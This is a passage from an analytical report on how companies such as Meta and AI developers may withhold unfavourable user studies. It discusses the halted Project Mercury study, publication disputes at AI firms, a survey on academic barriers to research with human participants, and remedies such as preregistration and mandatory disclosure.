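| Why the research ended | Meta disliked the result and blamed the "existing media narrative" about the company | The study was a pilot, and its method did not work |
| What the result means | Facebook harms its users, and a staff researcher wrote that the study showed a "causal impact on social comparison" | People who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it |
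| What Meta told Congress | That it could not quantify harm to teenage girls, although it had evidence of harm | The brief relies on "cherry-picked quotes" and gives a misleading picture |

The lawyers also quoted an employee who worried that, if the results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

Meta's objection to the method is serious, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so. If they have read that Facebook is bad for them, they may expect to feel better without it and report that they do, whatever its real effect. Stone said that Meta had designed the study to overcome these "expectation effects", tried the design in a pilot, and stopped when the pilot failed.

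Meta could test this explanation with its own data if it had asked participants beforehand what they expected. Suppose well-being rose by 3 points on average. If it rose by 6 points among the half who expected to benefit and not at all among the others, expectations could explain the whole result. If it rose by 3 points in both halves, expectations probably could not explain it. If Meta released that comparison, outsiders could judge who is right.

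A flawed method is also a better reason to stop a study than to withhold its results. In *Allegations against Meta*, Morris quotes Stone as saying that other researchers' published deactivation studies had found the same effect. If those researchers could publish despite this weakness, Meta could have published its pilot with a warning about it. However, press accounts of the brief do not give the number or ages of the participants, so it is unclear how much Congress could have learned from the study about teenage girls.

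Meta asked the court to strike the documents from the record, and the judge set a hearing for January 2026. Jurors in the New Mexico and Los Angeles trials saw evidence of a halted Facebook study with similar findings, according to TechDefused. A federal judge in California mostly refused to decide a related case brought by the states without a trial (Law360, *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*). That trial opened in Oakland in August 2026, with a jury serving only to advise the judge (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*).

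Meta settled less than ten days later. It agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion and to change its products for teenagers, but admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The judge approved the deal the same day. The settlement did not resolve the school districts' own claims, and neither it nor the two verdicts established why Meta stopped Project Mercury.

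### Disputes at AI companies

The best-known publication dispute at an AI company began in November 2020, when Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove its employees' names from it. Gebru objected and soon left the company, in what Gebru called a dismissal and Google called a resignation. Google said that the paper ignored relevant research and that the company's reviewers had not had enough time, but Gebru disputed that explanation for the request. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, appeared in 2021. It warned that people read meaning into fluent text, but it reviewed existing research and did not include a user study.

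Later reports rely more on unnamed staff. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and could delay strategically important ones on generative AI for six months, mainly to protect its competitive position. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two researchers leaving. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research.

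An allegation closer to user studies came in September 2025, when The Washington Post reported claims by current and former Meta employees that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta rejected the claims and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, since 2022. That figure does not disprove the claims, because a company can approve a study and still withhold the results.

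In October 2025, Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, criticized the company in The New York Times for publishing estimates of users' mental health problems without figures from earlier months. He wanted OpenAI to report such figures regularly so that the public could see whether the problems were getting better or worse. His criticism is reasonable, but it is not evidence that OpenAI was hiding a worsening trend.

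None of these cases shows that an AI company suppressed a damaging finding about chatbot users, but that is weak evidence that it has never happened. Project Mercury became public about six years after it began, and only because of a lawsuit.

### What universities lack

University researchers rarely need a manager's permission to publish. Bo and colleagues surveyed AI safety and ethics researchers on how severely various barriers had affected their ability to do research with human participants. The table gives the average ratings, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

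| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 |
| Ethics compliance | 1.0 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

The survey is good evidence about universities but very weak evidence about companies. The low rating for publication suggests that respondents have little trouble getting these studies accepted by the journals and conferences where they usually publish, but the question did not cover permission from an employer. Also, 66 of the 93 respondents were academics, and only seven worked in industry. If all seven had given publication the maximum rating of 4 and the other 86 had averaged 0.76, the overall average would still have been 1.0.

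It may also understate the barriers in universities. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and looked for people who had published at least one paper or held a senior post. People who left the field because they could not fund a study were unlikely to be recruited.

User studies can cost far more than computational work. One interviewee had a fully developed proposal for a neuroscience-based study of how people interact with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another put the cost of computational work at less than $1,000 per paper.

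That comparison is extreme because it sets an expensive kind of human study against a cheap kind of computational one. Short online experiments can cost far less. The basic fees for the 3,132 people who answered questions about films were 30 pence each, or about £940 in total, before bonuses and other costs. Longer trials cost more: Google DeepMind paid participants in its five-day trial $20 an hour plus $4 for finishing. If each session took half an hour, paying the 999 people who completed all five would have cost about $54,000. Money is therefore a bigger obstacle to studying attachment and habits than to studying whether people accept a wrong answer.

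The time and participants a study needs are harder to reduce. One interviewee had to recruit several times because scammers kept answering the advertisements. Others, who worked on health, struggled to reach doctors and patients. Another interviewee's colleague was running a large study with people but wanted to return to benchmarks, which can give a good result in a few months.

Universities also have limited access to models, a problem the survey did not ask about. Researchers outside a company can usually send messages to its chatbot, but they cannot inspect its internal activity, stop the company from changing it or randomly assign its ordinary users to different versions. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking, for example, depended on altering a model's internal activity, so the researchers used a model they could download.

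Some academics also value studies with people less than others do. Bo and colleagues described four risks to their respondents and asked how useful different methods would be for each. Some methods involved people, such as testing a safeguard with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. For a serious risk that already exists, social scientists and others with a sociotechnical background rated the methods with people 0.74 points higher on average than those without. Technical researchers rated them about 0.4 points higher.

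One of the four risks, that programmers who rely on AI will lose their skills, is close to overreliance. The survey's designers classed it as a current but low risk. For risks of that type, the fitted estimates imply that sociotechnical researchers preferred methods that involve people by about 0.4 points, while technical researchers had almost no preference.

Some of the sceptics' reasons are sound. One interviewee called existing experiments on how people use AI "really methodologically poorly designed". Another questioned how researchers measure trust, which is a fair complaint because the main scales have weaknesses. Other interviewees described pressures that have little to do with evidence. Some students had supervisors who opposed research with people or cared only about benchmarks. A researcher in a theoretical group avoided such studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss them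 as "woman" research.

However, respondents in every discipline said they would value doing more research with people, so lack of interest is not the main problem. They were especially keen on field studies, which are among the slowest to arrange.

### Possible remedies

Preregistration would at least make missing studies visible. If researchers had publicly registered all 20 studies in the example before starting, readers would know that ten had not appeared and could work out that the true share of adverse results was between 10% (if all ten missing studies were reassuring) and 60% (if all ten were adverse). That range is wide, but it would show readers that they shouldn't rely on the published figure of 20%.

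Registration works only if it is compulsory, or at least usual. A company that registers only the studies it expects to go well will look more open than it is. Small pilots are a particular difficulty because researchers often don't register them, and according to Meta, Project Mercury never got beyond a pilot. A registry would need to include any pilot that measures harm and, if the study stops there, record why.

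Journals can help by accepting a paper based on its study plan, before anyone knows the results. This keeps them from favoring striking findings, but does not help if a company decides not to submit a paper.

Joint studies could combine a company's users with a university's freedom to publish. Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits could arrange for academics to use company data under independent ethics oversight. The contract matters more than who is named on the paper. It should let the outside team keep its own copy of the data and publish without the company's approval, although the company could have, say, a month to check for private information. The ethics review should cover the whole project, which did not happen when Facebook and Cornell divided the work on the emotional contagion experiment.

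Even then, the company would choose its partners and could refuse to work with them again. Academics who need its data for future papers may hesitate to ask awkward questions.

Legal rights of access would reduce that dependence. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study certain risks to society. They can use it to study a particular chatbot only if the service falls into one of those categories. Logs alone seldom establish what caused a harm, so a law would be more useful if it also let approved researchers see the results of a company's own experiments, in which the company has already randomised its users.

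Another option is to require developers to disclose their user studies in the reports they publish with new models. A developer could list every study with human participants that it completed before release, along with the number of participants, the main outcome and what it changed as a result. This would take little extra work, since the studies would already exist. It would also show when a developer had run no such studies, which may be a more common problem than leaving them unpublished.

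Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of large listed companies for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the world's 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Acknowledging a risk is much easier than publishing evidence of it. The sample leaves out several leading AI developers because they are not publicly traded.

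Saeri and colleagues cite a more encouraging precedent. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. But emissions have a common unit, whereas two developers could measure overreliance with different tasks and error rates and get figures that aren't comparable. A reporting rule for overreliance would therefore have to specify how to measure it.

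Regulators can also compel companies to hand over findings. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. If the companies hold unpublished studies of harm to users, the investigation may uncover some of them.

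The public may not see what regulators learn, however. Meta's settlement gives an independent auditor access to its internal data and documents, but the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute, whom Bansal and Hendrix quote. Documents in court cases can also stay sealed. The judge in the Oakland case called the number of documents Meta wanted to keep sealed "shocking", according to Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears*.

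Subpoenas and lawsuits also give companies a reason not to run more studies. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by limiting the use in court of studies that companies publish promptly. US law already has a similar rule for repairs, under which plaintiffs generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent. The protection would have to depend on publication, or it would also protect companies that hide their findings. Even then, some people with good claims would lose evidence that could have helped them win.
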